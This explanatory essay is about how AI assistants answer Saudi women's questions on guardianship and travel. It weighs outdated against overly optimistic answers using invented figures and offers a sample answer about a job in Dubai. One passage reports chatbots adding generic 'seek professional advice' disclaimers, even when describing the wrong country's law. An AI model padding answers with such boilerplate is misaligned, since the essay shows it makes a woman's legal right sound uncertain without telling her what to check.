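A summary of an accurate source can still mislead if it leaves something out. UN Geneva (2024) reported that members of the UN women's rights committee praised Saudi Arabia for promoting women's economic empowerment but questioned its progress in abolishing guardianship. A summary that kept only the praise would overstate the reform.

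Officials can reduce the risk by checking how old and how thorough their documents are. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada (2026) lists the date of each document in its Saudi package and updated the list in February 2026. Landinfo (2025), the Norwegian body that researches asylum seekers' countries, warns in a reply on marriage guardians that it writes such replies to short deadlines and sometimes uses a narrower range of sources than in its longer reports.

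### Which error costs more

Answers that are outdated or overstate the restrictions probably affect more women, because they could discourage any woman who asks about a job or a trip. Answers that overstate the reforms seriously endanger fewer women, but if the police return one of them to a violent family, she may be unable to leave again.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 adult Saudi women ask an assistant whether they can leave home or travel, and 20 of them have violent relatives. If the assistant tells them all that they need a guardian's permission, and 5% give up their plans, 50 women lose an opportunity. If it tells them all that nobody can interfere, and the police return one in ten of the 20 at risk, two women go back to violent homes. The second answer does more harm if one forced return is worse than 25 lost opportunities.

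Many people would say that it is, at least if most of the opportunities were holidays, but the answer is less obvious if they were careers. The 50 may also include women who stayed with violent relatives because they thought they couldn't leave, which would make the first assistant's error much more serious.

Which error does more harm depends on who relies on the answer. An employer who overstates the restrictions harms women and gains nothing, while one who overstates the reform will usually treat them lawfully. For an asylum official, overstating the reform is probably the worse error, because it directly affects the judgment of whether a woman would be safe in Saudi Arabia.

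### A full answer

Suppose a 26-year-old Saudi woman in Jeddah has a job offer in Dubai. Her father is against it, and in late 2026 she asks an assistant whether he can stop her from going. A good answer would be:

A Saudi woman with a job offer in Dubai may turn it down if a chatbot wrongly tells her that she needs her father's permission to go. Since August 2019, Saudi women aged 21 and over have been able to get a passport and travel abroad without a guardian's consent, so her father can't stop her at the airport by refusing permission. Saudi law doesn't require his consent for her to take a job either. She can renew her passport through her own Absher account, confirm the current travel rule with the Saudi passports directorate, and ask her employer which permit she needs to work in Dubai. An answer that overstates the reforms could also harm her. A court or the security authorities can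 still ban someone from travelling, and a woman involved in a court case, including one brought by her family, may book a trip she can't take if she doesn't first have a Saudi lawyer check for a ban. Her father could also report to the police that she has left home. It isn't clear how the police handle these reports now, but they have returned women to their families in the past, so a woman who is afraid of her father may put herself at risk if she tells him or anyone close to him about her plans before getting confidential advice.

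The first paragraph answers her question and is correct on its own. The answer leaves out marriage and release from prison, where guardians may still have a role, because neither affects this trip. If she had asked whether guardianship was over, the answer should have mentioned marriage near the beginning.

### Do the warnings bury the right?

One could object that the answer spends more words on what might go wrong than on the right to travel. A nervous reader may conclude that travel is risky, although most women of 26 will face neither a ban nor a police report. Women who don't know their rights, a problem a Riyadh counsellor described to The National, could easily read a long list of exceptions as a "no".

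The objection is right about general disclaimers. New York's warning not to treat the chatbot's responses as legal advice applied equally to correct and incorrect answers, so a business owner couldn't tell which to doubt. All the chatbots Ryan and Hardie tested recommended professional advice, including when they described the wrong country's law. Adding that recommendation to an answer about Saudi passports would make the woman's legal right sound less certain without telling her what to check.

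The warnings in the sample are more useful because each describes a specific problem and a way to address it, but they could still discourage some women. Suppose that in the invented group of 1,000, they discourage about ten (1%) of the 980 women who are not at risk and prevent one of the two forced returns. The warnings are then worth including only if one forced return is worse than ten lost opportunities.

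An assistant can improve that trade-off by saying whom a warning is for. A warning that begins "If you are afraid of him" lets a woman whose father is only disappointed skip the advice. The assistant could also ask one question about her safety and give the details on police reports only if she needs them, though a woman whose family reads her phone may not want to answer.

Nobody seems to have tested how Saudi women react to such warnings. A researcher could give one group only the first paragraph of the sample answer and another group all of it, then ask each woman whether she would accept the job and what she would do first. If the full answer made women turn down the job but didn't make those afraid of their families more careful, the warnings would need to be shorter.
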